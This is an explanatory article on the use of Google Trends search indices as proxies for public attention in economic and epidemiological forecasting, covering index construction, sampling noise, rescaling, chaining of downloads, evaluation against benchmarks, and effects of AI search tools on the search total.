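# Search-engine query volumes as a proxy for public attention in forecasting models

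## What search indices record and how forecasters test them

Search-engine query volume measures how often people in a given place and period search for a particular word or phrase. Economists, political scientists and epidemiologists cannot directly observe how much people think about or seek information on a subject such as inflation, unemployment or influenza, so they use query volume as a proxy for this public attention. Forecasters add it to models of prices, jobs, output, financial markets and disease to try to reduce forecast errors.

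Forecasters use search data largely for practical reasons. Frequent surveys are expensive, so pollsters ask most questions only occasionally, whereas Mellon (2013) noted in *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?* that search data are weekly, free and available for almost every country. Agencies usually publish an economic figure some weeks after the period it covers and often revise it months later. Search data for the same period arrive almost at once, so forecasters can use them for a nowcast, an estimate of the present or the very recent past made before the official figure appears.

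Most of the research uses Google Trends, a public index of search interest that goes back to January 2004. Moon and Barlev report in *Google Search Data for Psychological Scientists* that Google handles more than 90 per cent of the world's searches, though Russians more often use Yandex and China blocks Google search.

Forecasting with search data slightly predates Google's tool for it. As far as Choi and Varian (2012) could establish in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, Ettredge and co-authors published the first such paper in 2005. They took six job-hunting terms, among them "resume" and "job listings", and found that over 77 weeks the terms' share of all searches, averaged over 60 days, moved with the US unemployment figures that followed. Researchers had no convenient source of such data until 2008, when Google released a free service named Insights for Search, according to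 *Google's MIDAS Touch*, an article on forecasting UK unemployment. In April 2009 Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, and his colleague Hyunyoung Choi announced their first results in a blog post. In *Predicting the Present with Google Trends* (2009), they proposed only to use searches from early March to estimate March car sales, which the government would not report until mid-April. That July they applied search data to jobless claims in *Predicting Initial Claims for Unemployment Benefits* (2009). The 2012 journal article, which grew out of that work, has well over a thousand citations, and forecasters still use its method as a template.

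### From searches to an index

What Google publishes is a search index, a series of relative search interest, and not a count of searches. Write q(t) for the number of searches for a term in period t, and N(t) for the number of all searches in the same place and period. The search share is

s(t) = q(t) / N(t)

and the search index expresses each share as a percentage of the highest share in the span the user has downloaded, to the nearest whole number:

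index(t) = 100 × s(t) / max s

The denominator does more work than one might expect. Suppose people search for a term exactly 1,000 times in each of three periods, while searching as a whole grows:

| Period | Searches for the term, q | All searches, N | Search share, s | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 125,000 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 50 |

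A search index is proportional to q/N, where q is the number of searches for a term and N is the total number of searches. If N doubles while q stays the same, the index halves. For small changes, the index's growth rate is roughly the growth rate of q minus that of N. The index can therefore rise while searches for the term fall, if all other searches fall faster.

Google divides by total searches because otherwise the places with the most searches would always rank highest, and almost every term would seem to have grown since 2004 simply because people search more. Whether this suits a forecaster depends on the target. The resulting share is the right quantity if attention means a subject's place among all the things people look up. But for forecasting a count, such as the number of people who will claim benefits next week, the query count q(t) would be better, because the share also changes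 with total searches N(t). Slow growth in N(t) does little harm, since a trend term in the model can absorb it. A sudden jump is worse. If a major event prompts a surge of other searches, the index for "unemployment benefits" dips even though just as many people are looking up how to claim.

A value of 100 marks the term's own peak and does not show how many searches there were, so an obscure word and a very common one both reach 100 when downloaded separately. Because the peak is always set to 100, a new record lowers all the earlier values (rescaling). Google also computes the index from a sample of searches, so two downloads of the same series can differ (sampling noise).

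The quantity q(t) also excludes some searches for the term. Google drops repeated searches by the same person over a short time, and searches made by its own products, including AI Mode and AI Overviews. It knowingly leaves in some automated and spam searches, because removing them would show spammers which of their queries it had detected. Terms with low volume appear as 0. In *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, a review of 360 studies, Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons point out that the threshold is secret, so a zero may mean no searches or too few to reach it.

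The user also has to decide what counts as the term. A keyword covers the words typed, whereas a "topic" adds misspellings, translations and related phrases, though Google does not disclose which ones. Google's software also assigns queries to categories, such as "Trucks & SUVs", by probability, so a search for "apple" may count partly as computing and partly as food. The words people search for also change over time. Hölzl and colleagues note that people looked up the same pandemic as "coronavirus", "covid" or "pandemic", so an index for any one of those words could fall because people had switched to another.

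### Why people search

Even a perfect count would leave out the motive. For forecasting it helps to separate people who search because a subject worries them, people who search because they have just seen it in the news, and people who search because they have something to get done, such as filing a claim for unemployment benefit. The index adds them all together:

q(t) = q_worry(t) + q_news(t) + q_task(t)

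A search index measures attention regardless of motive, so nobody can tell from the index alone how much of it is concern, the part that comes from worry. Mellon, in *Making Inferences About Elections and Public Opinion Using Incidentally Collected Data*, notes that somebody who searched for "Trump" during the Republican primaries might have wanted to vote for him, find something damaging about him, or book a room in one of his hotels. Other words in the query can help, as in "trump hotel", but the motive often remains unclear.

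The search motive that matters to a forecaster depends on how searches are expected to relate to the target. For benefit claims, the relevant motive is completing a task, since someone who types "file for unemployment" may well be in the official count within days, however anxious they feel. Concern is more likely to matter in a model of household spending, because people who fear for their jobs put off buying a car. The relevant motive is less clear for inflation expectations, which a household may revise after noticing prices, even without much worry. A model of share trading can use attention from almost any source, since an investor who looks up a company may trade in it whatever prompted the search. Influenza models need searches by people who are ill, so searches prompted by news reports about influenza add error. Google Flu Trends, Google's former influenza estimator, made this problem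 well known.

News coverage is a particular problem for forecasters who use searches to measure public concern. Ripberger (2011), in *Capturing Curiosity*, found that a search measure moved together with the number of *New York Times* stories on health care, global warming and terrorism, and took this as support for searches as a measure of public attention. It does support that use, but a series that follows the newspapers may record little beyond what they printed, which makes it less useful for measuring concern. If the model already contains a measure of news coverage, such a series may add nothing. Hölzl and colleagues note that search volumes often swing widely while people's attitudes stay fairly stable, as one would expect if events and media coverage drive much of the searching.

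A regression can use search volume to forecast behavior even when people search for different reasons, as long as the mix of reasons stays the same. Suppose that in an ordinary week there are 1,000 searches for "unemployment benefits", 800 of them from people about to claim. If news coverage of a legislative debate on extending benefits then doubles searches to 2,000, but still only 800 come from people about to claim, a model fitted on ordinary weeks will wrongly forecast a surge in claims.

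### Search series against a survey

Researchers can test whether a search index measures concern by comparing it with a survey that asks people about their concerns. *Internet search data and issue salience* (Mellon, 2014) compares weekly Google search data for the United States from 2004 to 2010 with a long-running Gallup question that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem.

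Each candidate series had to pass three tests in order. The first was face validity, meaning that the search term looked like a plausible measure of the issue. The second was content validity. Mellon examined the actual queries behind the series to see, for example, whether "jobs" reflected people looking for work or people looking up a film about Steve Jobs. A researcher can remove irrelevant queries at this stage and try again. The third was criterion validity, meaning that the series correlated with the survey answers.

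Searches could stand in for the survey on four issues (fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism) but did less well on others. Fuel is perhaps the most natural success. Gallup's *Fuel Prices Now Clearly Americans' No. 2 Concern* reports that the share of Americans naming fuel and energy prices as the top problem rose from 6 per cent in January 2008 to 17 per cent in May and 25 per cent in June. Such a large, fast swing in concern about something people pay for every week gives a search series a lot of variation to track. When opinion on an issue hardly moves, noise dominates the comparison.

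Most of the plausible-looking search series tested in the United States, Spain and the United Kingdom failed validation. Mellon reports that only 5 of 20 US series passed the content and criterion checks. In parallel work, 5 of 12 passed in Spain and 14 of 39 in the United Kingdom. Hölzl and colleagues found that the large majority of the studies they reviewed did not test whether their search measure captured what the researchers assumed it did.

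Some of the failures may be due to the search terms rather than the issues. *Googling environmental issues*, a later study, used an iterative search to find 39 specialised environmental queries whose combined movements correlated with Gallup's question, although the environment is not among Mellon's four issues. However, trying more terms makes it easier to find some that fit by luck. Comparison with surveys also has limits. Mellon doubts that polls should be called a gold standard, and agreement with a survey of concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good forecast. A series that does not match Gallup may still predict benefit claims very well, because the people searching have a task to complete.

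### The standard test

Whether searches improve a forecast is a separate question, and forecasters have a fairly settled way of asking it. They build a benchmark model without search data, add the search index, and compare the errors of the two models on periods that neither model has used for fitting. Choi and Varian did this with monthly US sales of motor vehicles and parts. Their benchmark predicted the (log) sales y of month t from the previous month and the same month a year earlier:

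y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + c·y(t−12) + error

The rival model added search indices x(t) for the same month:

y(t) = a + b·y(t−1) + c·y(t−12) + d·x(t) + error

They added two search indices to the benchmark model, for the categories "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance". Over the whole sample, 2004 to mid-2011, this raised adjusted R² (the share of the variation that the model accounts for, with a penalty for extra variables) from 0.71 to 0.81. On its own this is weak evidence, since adding a variable nearly always improves a regression's fit to past data a little. They therefore tested both models out of sample, forecasting each month from June 2005 onward using only earlier data. The mean absolute error was 6.34 per cent for the benchmark and 5.66 per cent with searches, a ratio of 0.89. The improvement was larger during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, when the errors were 8.86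 and 6.96 per cent, a ratio of 0.79.

Choi and Varian chose the two categories after "a little experimentation" with the fit over the full sample, which weakens the test because their choice drew on the same months that the models then had to forecast. In *Replicating "Predicting the present with Google trends"*, Coupé (2018) downloaded the data again and got similar estimates for the original period, with searches raising adjusted R² from 0.71 to 0.78. When Coupé extended the sample to July 2017, searches raised it only from 0.85 to 0.86, and the coefficient on "Trucks & SUVs" shrank from 0.95 to 0.34. For New Zealand, the gain over the longer period was negligible. These comparisons are all in-sample, so they do not show that the forecasting gain disappeared, but the "Trucks & SUVs" coefficient changed too much with the longer sample to be reliable.

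#### Correlation and added predictive value

Most economic series resemble their own recent past, which forecasters already have, so a search index can track a series closely and still add little to a forecast. Much of the enthusiasm for search data nevertheless rests on charts in which the two rise and fall together. Initial claims, the weekly number of Americans who file for unemployment benefit, are an extreme case. Choi and Varian found that last week's claims alone gave an R² of 0.961, and that adding two search categories raised it to 0.962. In 2005, Ettredge and co-authors found that their search terms lost statistical significance once they included the previous month's unemployment in the equation, though they suspected this was partly because the period they had studied was short and calm.

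Adding searches made the out-of-sample forecasts of claims worse, raising the error from 3.37 to 3.68 per cent, a relative error of 1.09. (The article gives the loss as 5.95 per cent, which does not follow from its own two figures.) Within the recession, searches lowered the error from 3.98 to 3.44 per cent, a relative error of 0.86. Choi and Varian take this as a sign that searches help at turning points, where a model built on the recent past is weakest. That reading is reasonable, but the recession was dated in hindsight. A forecaster in early 2008 would not have known the dates and would have needed a rule, fixed beforehand, for when to trust the searches.

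Added predictive value is the reduction in error when search data are added to a model that already includes the other available indicators. The Choi and Varian benchmarks are weak by that standard because they use only the target's own history. A statistical office or central bank also has business surveys, prices, payroll records and other data, some of it available nearly as quickly as Google's. Improving on these benchmarks therefore shows that searches contain some information, but not whether they add to what such institutions already have.

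#### Could the difference be chance?

Suppose the relative error comes out at 0.95. Over a few dozen months, one lucky quarter could produce that. The usual check is a test that the econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. For each test period, take the benchmark's absolute (or squared) error and subtract the error of the model with searches:

d(t) = |e_benchmark(t)| − |e_search(t)|

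Then average d(t) over the test periods and divide by the standard error of that average:

DM = mean of d / standard error of the mean

If the two models are equally accurate, the average should be near zero. In a long test, DM then roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±1.96 occur by chance about one time in twenty. The standard error has to allow for the tendency of errors in neighbouring periods to be similar. The benchmark, however, is the larger model with the search coefficient set to zero. In such nested pairs, the larger model loses a little accuracy by estimating a coefficient that may really be zero, and the normal approximation no longer holds. The usual cut-off then tends to be too strict for testing whether searches have any predictive content, so many forecasters use an adjusted version of the test.

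Choi and Varian reported their errors without a test of this kind, an omission that matters most when there are few forecasts. In slides on monthly housing sales, they fitted a benchmark of trend and seasonal components to data from 2004 to 2009 and forecast 2010. Adding search data cut the mean absolute error from 16 to 12 per cent. The relative error of 0.75 is impressive, but it rests on only twelve monthly forecasts, and two or three good months could account for most of the improvement. Such tests also do not protect against trying many keywords. If a forecaster tries twenty useless ones, on average one will pass at the 5 per cent level.

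#### Data as they stood at the time

An out-of-sample test is supposed to reproduce the position of somebody forecasting at the time, and for that the data must be those of the time as well. A series as it stood on a given date is a vintage. Agencies revise their figures, so a researcher who downloads today's version of the 2008 sales data hands the benchmark model numbers that nobody had in 2008. That can flatter the benchmark and hide a real contribution from searches. The bias can also run the other way. Google has changed its methods, with improvements to its data collection that took effect in January 2016 and January 2022, and a freshly drawn sample of old searches need not match the one that a forecaster saw. (Rescaling by itself does less damage than one might fear: it multiplies the whole series by a constant, and a linear regression offsets that with a different coefficient, apart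 from the rounding.)

The differences may be small. Coupé found that both the sales figures and the search series had shifted slightly since Choi and Varian used them. In *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?*, Varian compared a series on welfare and unemployment downloaded in 2011 with the same series from 2017, and found that one was approximately a stretched and shifted copy of the other. But that category is broad and covers a great many searches, and a series for a rare phrase may be less stable. Varian advises saving the data used at the time of estimation, as one should with government statistics. This matters more for search data, because economists can often look up what an agency first published, while an unsaved Google Trends series may be impossible to recover.

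## "GDP growth": one query downloaded many times

The two downloads that Varian compared were made six years apart and had nearly the same shape, but they covered a broad category of searches. Identical requests for a narrower term can return very different series. Medeiros and Pires (2021), in *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, repeatedly downloaded the series for "GDP Growth" from January 2009 to January 2019, for Brazil and for the United States. Three downloads for Brazil had pairwise correlations of only 0.50 to 0.56, and the range for the United States was 0.52 to 0.66. One of the Brazilian downloads peaked on a different date from the other two. Rescaling cannot explain the low correlations, because multiplying a series by a constant leaves them unchanged.

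Medeiros and Pires propose averaging many downloads. The correlation between the averages of two separate sets of seven downloads rose to 0.92 for Brazil and 0.95 for the United States.

That is roughly the improvement one would expect if each download were the true search share plus an independent random error. Let r be the fraction of a download's variance that comes from real changes in searching. Two downloads share that part and nothing else, so their correlation is r. Averaging n downloads keeps the real variation and divides the variance of the error by n, which gives a correlation between two such averages of

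r(n) = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The mean correlations for single downloads were 0.54 in Brazil and 0.58 in the United States. From these, the formula predicts 0.89 and 0.91 for averages of seven, slightly below what Medeiros and Pires found. On this reading, a little under half of the variation in a single download was noise. Averaging does not remove errors that all the downloads share, such as those caused by searches that Google leaves out every time.

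Noise of this size matters most to a forecaster who must choose among many search terms. Medeiros and Pires simulated that situation with 20 economic terms, each downloaded 14 times per country. In each of 1,000 rounds, they created an artificial target with known predictors by picking five terms from one download, combining them with random weights and adding random noise of equal variance. They then applied LASSO, a form of regression that selects variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero, to each of the other 13 downloads. In a second version, the average of seven downloads generated the target and the average of the other seven supplied the candidate terms.

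LASSO selected 51 to 63 per cent of the variables correctly with single US downloads and 65 to 74 per cent with averages, depending on how Medeiros and Pires drew the weights. For Brazil, averaging raised the rates from 56–68 to 68–76 per cent. The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of averaging. In the first version, the target contains the sampling noise of one download, whereas real unemployment or output does not depend on which searches Google sampled. Medeiros and Pires also do not report separately how many of the 15 irrelevant terms LASSO selected.

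They then tried real data on new cases of severe acute respiratory syndrome in Brazil in 2020, most of them presumably Covid-19. The official counts arrived about two weeks late. They fitted a LASSO model to data from February–May 2020, using only searches for terms such as "COVID symptoms" and "coronavirus hospital" (in Portuguese), and produced nowcasts from June to the end of the year. With eight single downloads, the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, ranged from 900.6 to 1,341. Averaging the eight gave a lower error than any of them, 888.6. For deaths, the averaged data gave an error of 149.2, which beat the typical single download (159.3) but not the best one (144.4). Nobody could have known in June which download would do best, so this exception doesn't justify using a single one.

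The spread between the downloads is more striking than the gain from averaging. Medeiros and Pires expect downloads to differ little for popular searches, and these were some of the most popular of the year, yet the worst download produced an error 51 per cent above that of the average. The test has no benchmark model that uses past cases, so it does not measure added predictive value.

### How common the problem is

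Downloads for some other search terms are more consistent than those for "GDP growth". For *Is Google Trends a quality data source?*, Cebrián and Domenech (2022) downloaded data on English-language travel searches for Graz, Innsbruck, Salzburg and Vienna on six days in February and March 2021, requesting the same period each time, from mid-2010 to early 2017. The later downloads had correlations of 0.79 to 0.94 with the first. They then fed each download into the same model of tourist arrivals. For Graz, the highest and lowest one-month forecasts differed by 2,681 arrivals, about 5 per cent of the monthly average. For Vienna, the difference was under 1 per cent. Forecasts can therefore stay fairly stable even when the correlation between downloads is only around 0.8, at least when the model also includes past values of the variable being forecast.

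Many forecasters avoid the worst of the noise by using very common words. D'Amuri and Marcucci (2012), in *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting unemployment*, chose "jobs" partly because it was the most popular job-search keyword they found. There was about one search containing "jobs" for every ten that contained "facebook" at the latter's peak. They downloaded their data on a single day, 17 July 2011, which would be risky for "GDP growth" but is much less so for a word that common. (Medeiros and Pires count the 2017 version of that article among those that recognise the sampling problem and propose a solution.)

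Chauvet, Gabriel and Lutz (2016), in *Mortgage default risk*, pooled their search terms instead. Google Trends lets users join queries with a plus sign and returns one combined series. Their monthly index of worry about mortgage default combines eleven queries, including "foreclosure help" and "mortgage help". Americans searched for "mortgage help" 594,000 times in 2012, well after the worst of the housing crisis. Pooling increases the number of matching searches in Google's sample, and the noise in the series depends largely on that number.

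### Why rare terms are noisier

Suppose that Google samples n searches from a period and that a fraction s of all searches are for the term. The sample will then contain on average

k = n·s

hits. For a rare term in a small random sample, the actual number of hits varies around k with a standard deviation of about √k. As a fraction of k itself, the error is therefore

√k / k = 1/√k

The typical error is 5 hits (20 per cent) when there are 25 hits, and 50 (2 per cent) when there are 2,500. Halving the percentage error takes four times as many hits. Averaging seven downloads is like having seven times as many hits, so it cuts the percentage error by a factor of about 2.6.

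Data for the same search term are noisier for a small country than for a large one, and noisier daily than monthly, because each value is based on fewer hits. *Constructing Daily Economic Sentiment Indices Based on Google Trends* (2020) reports substantial sampling noise for small countries and US states.

Whether the noise swamps the series also depends on how much real searching varies. If the true share varies by a fraction v around its mean, two downloads have a correlation of about

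r = v² / (v² + 1/k)

If Brazilian interest in "GDP growth" really varied by 20 per cent from month to month (an invented figure), the correlations that Medeiros and Pires found would imply fewer than 30 sampled hits a month. By the same formula, a strongly seasonal term can look reliable on this test because its large real swings produce a high correlation between downloads even when each value is rather inaccurate.

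Google says that downloads differ noticeably only for terms with few searches, and then only slightly. In *Experimental Evaluation of Scale, and Patterns of Systematic Inconsistencies in Google Trends*, Behnen, Kessler and colleagues checked this by repeatedly requesting the same German series for several weeks. The search terms were "sofa", "dachdecker" (roofer) and "kurzarbeit" (short-time work), and their average search volumes came from an advertising tool. The table gives the average standard deviation between downloads as a percentage of the mean.

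| Keyword | Average search volume | Hourly data | Daily data | Weekly data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | about 200,000 | 87.4% | 5.8% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| dachdecker | about 40,000 | 33.3% | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| kurzarbeit | 21,000–27,000 | 38.4% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 100.9% |

The daily figures for "sofa" and "dachdecker" fit the square-root rule almost exactly, though Behnen and colleagues thought them surprisingly close to each other given how much the volumes differ. "Sofa" has five times the volume, so its error should be smaller by a factor of √5, or 2.2, and 12.8 divided by 5.8 is 2.2. The large weekly and monthly figures for "kurzarbeit" have a different cause. Few people searched for the word until the pandemic, when searches soared. Values are scaled so that this peak equals 100, which leaves most earlier values at or near 0, where even a change from 0 to 1 is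 enormous in relative terms.

The hourly figures are harder to explain. For each day from 16 to 18 April 2020, 35 requests for "sofa", the most popular of the three words, returned 0 for every hour. The two rarer words did get values for those days, although only the values for the 18th agreed well between downloads. Sampling noise cannot explain why only the most common word returned nothing but zeros, so the cause must be something else in Google's processing. In its explanation of the data, Google mentions only sampling and a threshold for rare searches, not the random noise that some data publishers add to protect privacy. Over the four quarters of 2019, Behnen and colleagues found that search volume accounted for only about half of the variation in the discrepancies. Part of the rest may arise because a straight line fits a square-root rule imperfectly.

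### Caches, zeros and changes of method

Averaging repeated downloads is slow. According to Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, Google stores the answer to each request and returns the same numbers to anyone who repeats it that day. A repeated request draws a new sample only after the store resets at midnight UTC. Seven independent downloads therefore take about a week, by which time a weekly nowcast is much less useful.

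For historical work the delay hardly matters. *Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (Bastianin, Rossini and Zoso, 2026) averages twelve downloads of every series, made on different days and from three machines. By the square-root rule, this cuts the sampling error to about 29 per cent of that in a single download. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020), a study of web-survey response, uses a more elaborate method. It moves a 244-day window forward one day at a time, so that 974 requests yield 244 separate readings for every day of 2016 and 2017. Each shifted window is a new request, which presumably avoids the stored answer. But many of the readings for a given day come from windows that end months later, so a forecaster could not have had them at the time.

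Zeros are a separate problem because averaging does not reliably fix them. A term near Google's privacy threshold jumps between 0 and a positive value without any real change in search interest. Researchers usually drop or pool such terms. Bastianin and colleagues dropped any series with more than 5 per cent zeros, which removed 13 of their 121 terms.

For their daily and city-level indices, Chauvet and colleagues pooled in the plain words "foreclosure" and "foreclosures", which are searched often enough to pass the threshold. A monthly index built with the two extra words had a correlation of 0.97 with the original, so the change made little difference nationally. It could still matter in the daily and city-level indices, because someone who searches for "foreclosures" may be looking for a cheap house to buy. Even with the extra words, only 16 of 20 cities had enough searches in every period.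 Las Vegas, where the housing bust was especially severe, was among the four that did not.

The record also changes when Google changes its methods. In 2011 Google revised how it assigns searches to places, and in 2016 and 2022 it improved its data collection. Djorno and colleagues cite an analysis by Myburgh that found higher search values after the change of January 2022 than before it. Prices were rising fast in many countries at that time, so a step in the series for "inflation" might be partly due to Google's change. A forecaster can correct a shift in level by adding a variable that equals 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, but this does not correct a change in the amount of noise or in the number of zeros.

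Other changes come without notice. Djorno and colleagues had been downloading weekly series for about 500 influenza-related terms in each US state. At the start of 2024, the number of zeros in their data rose by 40 per cent and stayed high. For "Nasal Congestion" in Alaska, the proportion of zeros more than doubled between a download in February 2024 and one in April. They suspect that Google updated its algorithm again. Much of the difference must lie in values for past weeks, since two months add only a few weeks to a series that starts in 2004. A model fitted in February would therefore have had different predictors for the same weeks by April. Djorno and colleagues pooled terms whose series move together, then smoothed and detrended the result, which improved their influenza forecasts.

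### When rescaling matters

Compared with all this, rescaling is easy to analyse. Suppose a new record peak multiplies every earlier value of the index by m, so that x′ = m·x. A regression fitted to the old download contains a term d·x. Fitted again to the new download, it gets the coefficient d/m, and the term becomes

(d/m)·x′ = (d/m)·(m·x) = d·x

The forecasts are the same as before. If the model uses logarithms, only the intercept changes, because log x′ = log m + log x. LASSO penalises large coefficients, and the size of a coefficient depends on the units, so forecasters should give every series the same variance before using it.

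The argument holds only if the forecaster refits the model to the new download. Applying an old coefficient to a new download gives a search effect that is wrong by a factor of m. A similar error occurs within a series when a forecaster keeps an old download and adds only the latest value from a new one. If the old download has scale factor c₁ and the new one c₂, the series changes by a factor of c₂/c₁ at the join, even if search activity stays the same.

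Fixed thresholds are also unreliable. If a rule warns of a downturn whenever the index passes 50, a new peak can rescale the index so that the rule no longer produces some of its past warnings. A researcher who tests the rule on today's download is therefore using a peak that had not yet occurred when those warnings were issued. Comparing terms is also unsafe when each series is downloaded separately. A simple average of two such series gives them weights that depend on their peaks rather than on how often people search for each term.

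Rounding does the most lasting damage. Rounding to a whole number can introduce an error of up to 0.5, which is 1 per cent of a value of 50, 10 per cent of 5 and 50 per cent of 1. When a large spike pushes the rest of a series down to low values, no regression coefficient can restore the lost detail.

### Joining downloads into one long series

Rescaling would be a minor nuisance if one request could supply a whole history at daily frequency. For long periods, though, Google returns only weekly or monthly values, so anyone who wants several years of daily data has to join many short downloads. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, did this for September 2019 to December 2024:

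1. They requested the data in windows of 250 days, each overlapping the last by 45 days, and rejected any window that did not come back in daily steps.
2. For each day of an overlap they divided the old window's value by the new one's. Both describe the same searches, so apart from noise and rounding the ratio should be constant.
3. They took the median of the logarithms of these ratios, after trimming the extremes where there were enough days, and converted it back into a scale factor. If the old window typically shows 40 where the new one shows 50, the factor is 0.8.
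4. They multiplied the whole new window by that factor and averaged the two sets of values in the overlap.
5. They repeated this for each following window and finally set the highest value of the joined series to 100.

The median keeps a few odd days from distorting the factor. The method still needs positive values in both windows, so it works poorly for terms with many zeros.

Errors also build up along the chain. Covering those 1,919 days takes ten windows, with nine joins between them. If each factor has an independent error of 3 per cent, the last window is off by about 9 per cent relative to the first (3 per cent times √9), which looks like a slow trend in public interest on a chart.

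Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2021), in *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, found that daily data fail to capture long-run trends. Their procedure, which they released as a software package, makes the daily series consistent with the weekly and monthly ones and reduces sampling noise. This is sensible because a monthly series since 2004 comes from one request and so has a single scale. A crude version would multiply all the daily values in a month by the factor that makes their average match the monthly figure. Bleher and Dimpfl (2022), in *Knitting Multi-Annual High-Frequency Google Trends to Predict Inflation and Consumption*, use regressions to join separate downloads of data at intervals from a month down to a minute.

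Chaining can also put different terms on one scale. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, starts from the case of Munich and Arnstorf, a small Bavarian town. In a joint request Munich's peak sets the 100, and Arnstorf gets 0 in every week, because Munich attracts several hundred times as many searches. West's solution is to compare them through intermediate terms. If the ratio of x to y comes from one request and the ratio of y to z from another, then

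x/z = (x/y)·(y/z)

West first builds a bank of "anchor" terms that range from very common to very rare. He requests them in overlapping groups of five to get the ratios between neighbours, and discards any pair in which either term peaks below 10, because rounding errors are large at that level. Multiplying the ratios along the chain expresses every anchor as a fraction of the reference term, "facebook". To place a new term, the program compares it with the anchor in the middle of the bank, moves to the more popular or less popular half depending on the result, and repeats this until it finds an anchor of similar popularity. For 200 Bavarian towns, this took an average of two requests per town. Munich came out at about 2 per cent of "facebook" and Arnstorf at about 0.003 per cent.

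How far apart should neighbouring anchors be? If they are very close, the chain needs many links, and if they are far apart, each link has a large rounding error. Let r be the popularity of each anchor relative to the next more popular one. The smaller then peaks at about 100r, and rounding leaves an uncertainty of about 1/(100r) in the ratio. Covering a total ratio R takes ln R / ln(1/r) links, so the uncertainty of the whole chain is about

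ln R / (100·r·ln(1/r))

This is smallest when r = 1/e, or about 0.37, the spacing West recommends. From Munich to Arnstorf, with R at roughly 670, the highest and lowest values that rounding allows would differ by about 18 per cent. West's error bounds cover only rounding. For a term as rare as Arnstorf, sampling noise adds further error, which may well be larger.

### The Google Trends API

Data on a constant scale would make much of this work unnecessary, and Google has begun to offer such data to a few users. In July 2025 it announced an early test version of a Google Trends API, which lets programs request data directly (Google 2025). The values are still relative, not counts of searches, but they keep the same scale from one request to the next. Users can therefore add the newest days to an old file, or compare dozens of terms, without chaining. The data are available by day, week, month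 or year, up to two days before the request.

The main limitation is that the API goes back only 1,800 days. A request in early December 2026 reaches the end of 2021 and yields about 59 monthly values. These miss the 2008 recession and the first year of the pandemic, and forecasters need episodes like these to test whether searches help at turning points. On the other hand, nearly all of the window now falls after the method change of January 2022. Because the window keeps moving, users who want a longer record will have to save the data themselves.

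Few people can use the API so far. In August 2026 Google was still taking applications for the test version and giving priority to developers who already had a definite use and could start soon. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) had no access when they described their archive of trending searches in *GoogleTrendArchive*, and kept collecting their data with a program that visits Google's website every day. Google also doesn't promise that the API will remove sampling noise or zeros. Until access widens, most forecasters will keep using the 0 to 100 index.

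### AI search and the denominator

AI tools can change the index by changing either part of the ratio q/N, the searches for a term divided by all searches. An AI system may run several searches to answer one question. If Google counted them all, both q and N would grow without any change in what people wanted to know. Google filters out the internal searches of AI Mode and AI Overviews, the parts of its search service that write answers, which should prevent this. In its explanation, Google does not say whether a question typed into AI Mode counts as a search, and it does not list searches by other companies' AI agents among those it removes.

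The total also moves for reasons unrelated to AI. D'Amuri and Marcucci noticed that their job-search series dipped at the end of every year, because Christmas-related searches inflate the total. Sport can also inflate it for a few hours. In July, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says Search Hit All-Time Usage High During World Cup* that, according to Google executive Nick Fox, Search had its highest usage on record during Argentina's comeback win over Egypt. If total searches in that period were, say, 10 per cent above normal, the index for a term with unchanged searches would have fallen by 9 per cent. A forecaster using hourly data might mistake this for a loss of interest, though it would hardly show in a monthly average.

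A lasting move from search engines to chatbots would be harder to spot. Suppose a fraction a of the searches for a term moves to chatbots, along with a fraction b of all searches. The search share then changes from s to

s·(1 − a) / (1 − b)

If a equals b, the index does not change, however many people have left. If 30 per cent of the searches for "inflation" moved (a) but only 10 per cent of all searches did (b), the index would fall by 22 per cent with no loss of public attention. People may be more inclined to ask a chatbot to explain inflation than to find a company's website, so a and b need not be close. Refitting the model on recent data would correct for a one-time shift, but during a gradual one the coefficient would always lag behind. The World Cup record does not rule this out, since Google's total usage can reach a new high while people take their questions about one subject elsewhere.

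## "Recession": a series dominated by a few weeks

Even when a search term is popular enough to have little sampling noise, most of the variation in its index may come from a handful of weeks, as it does for "recession". In May 2025 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, published the term's weekly search index from 30 October 2022 to 27 April 2025, a total of 131 values. The table lists two numbers in one cell for the week of 9 March 2025, 100 and 86. The 100 must be correct, because no other week reaches it.

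The values in that table have a median of 13, a mean of 17.5 and a standard deviation of 12.9. Only four exceed 34: those for the weeks of 4 August 2024 (54), 9 March 2025 (100), 30 March 2025 (73) and 6 April 2025 (86). These four weeks make up 3 per cent of the series but account for about 73 per cent of the variance. Without them, the standard deviation would be 6.5. About half of the remaining variation comes from a fall in the general level, from roughly 24 in the months up to May 2023 to 13 afterwards.

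Such a series has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. One measure of this is kurtosis:

kurtosis = mean of (x − x̄)⁴ / [mean of (x − x̄)²]²

Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution and about 22 for the "recession" series. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would produce a value of 100 less than once in ten billion weeks.

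Percentage changes in a series like this depend heavily on the starting point. ABC News reporter Christoforous (2025) wrote in *What is a recession, and is it possible to prepare for one?* that searches for "recession" were up 1,200 per cent. In the weekly table, the March peak is 670 per cent above the median week but 1,330 per cent above the two quietest weeks, at the end of December 2024.

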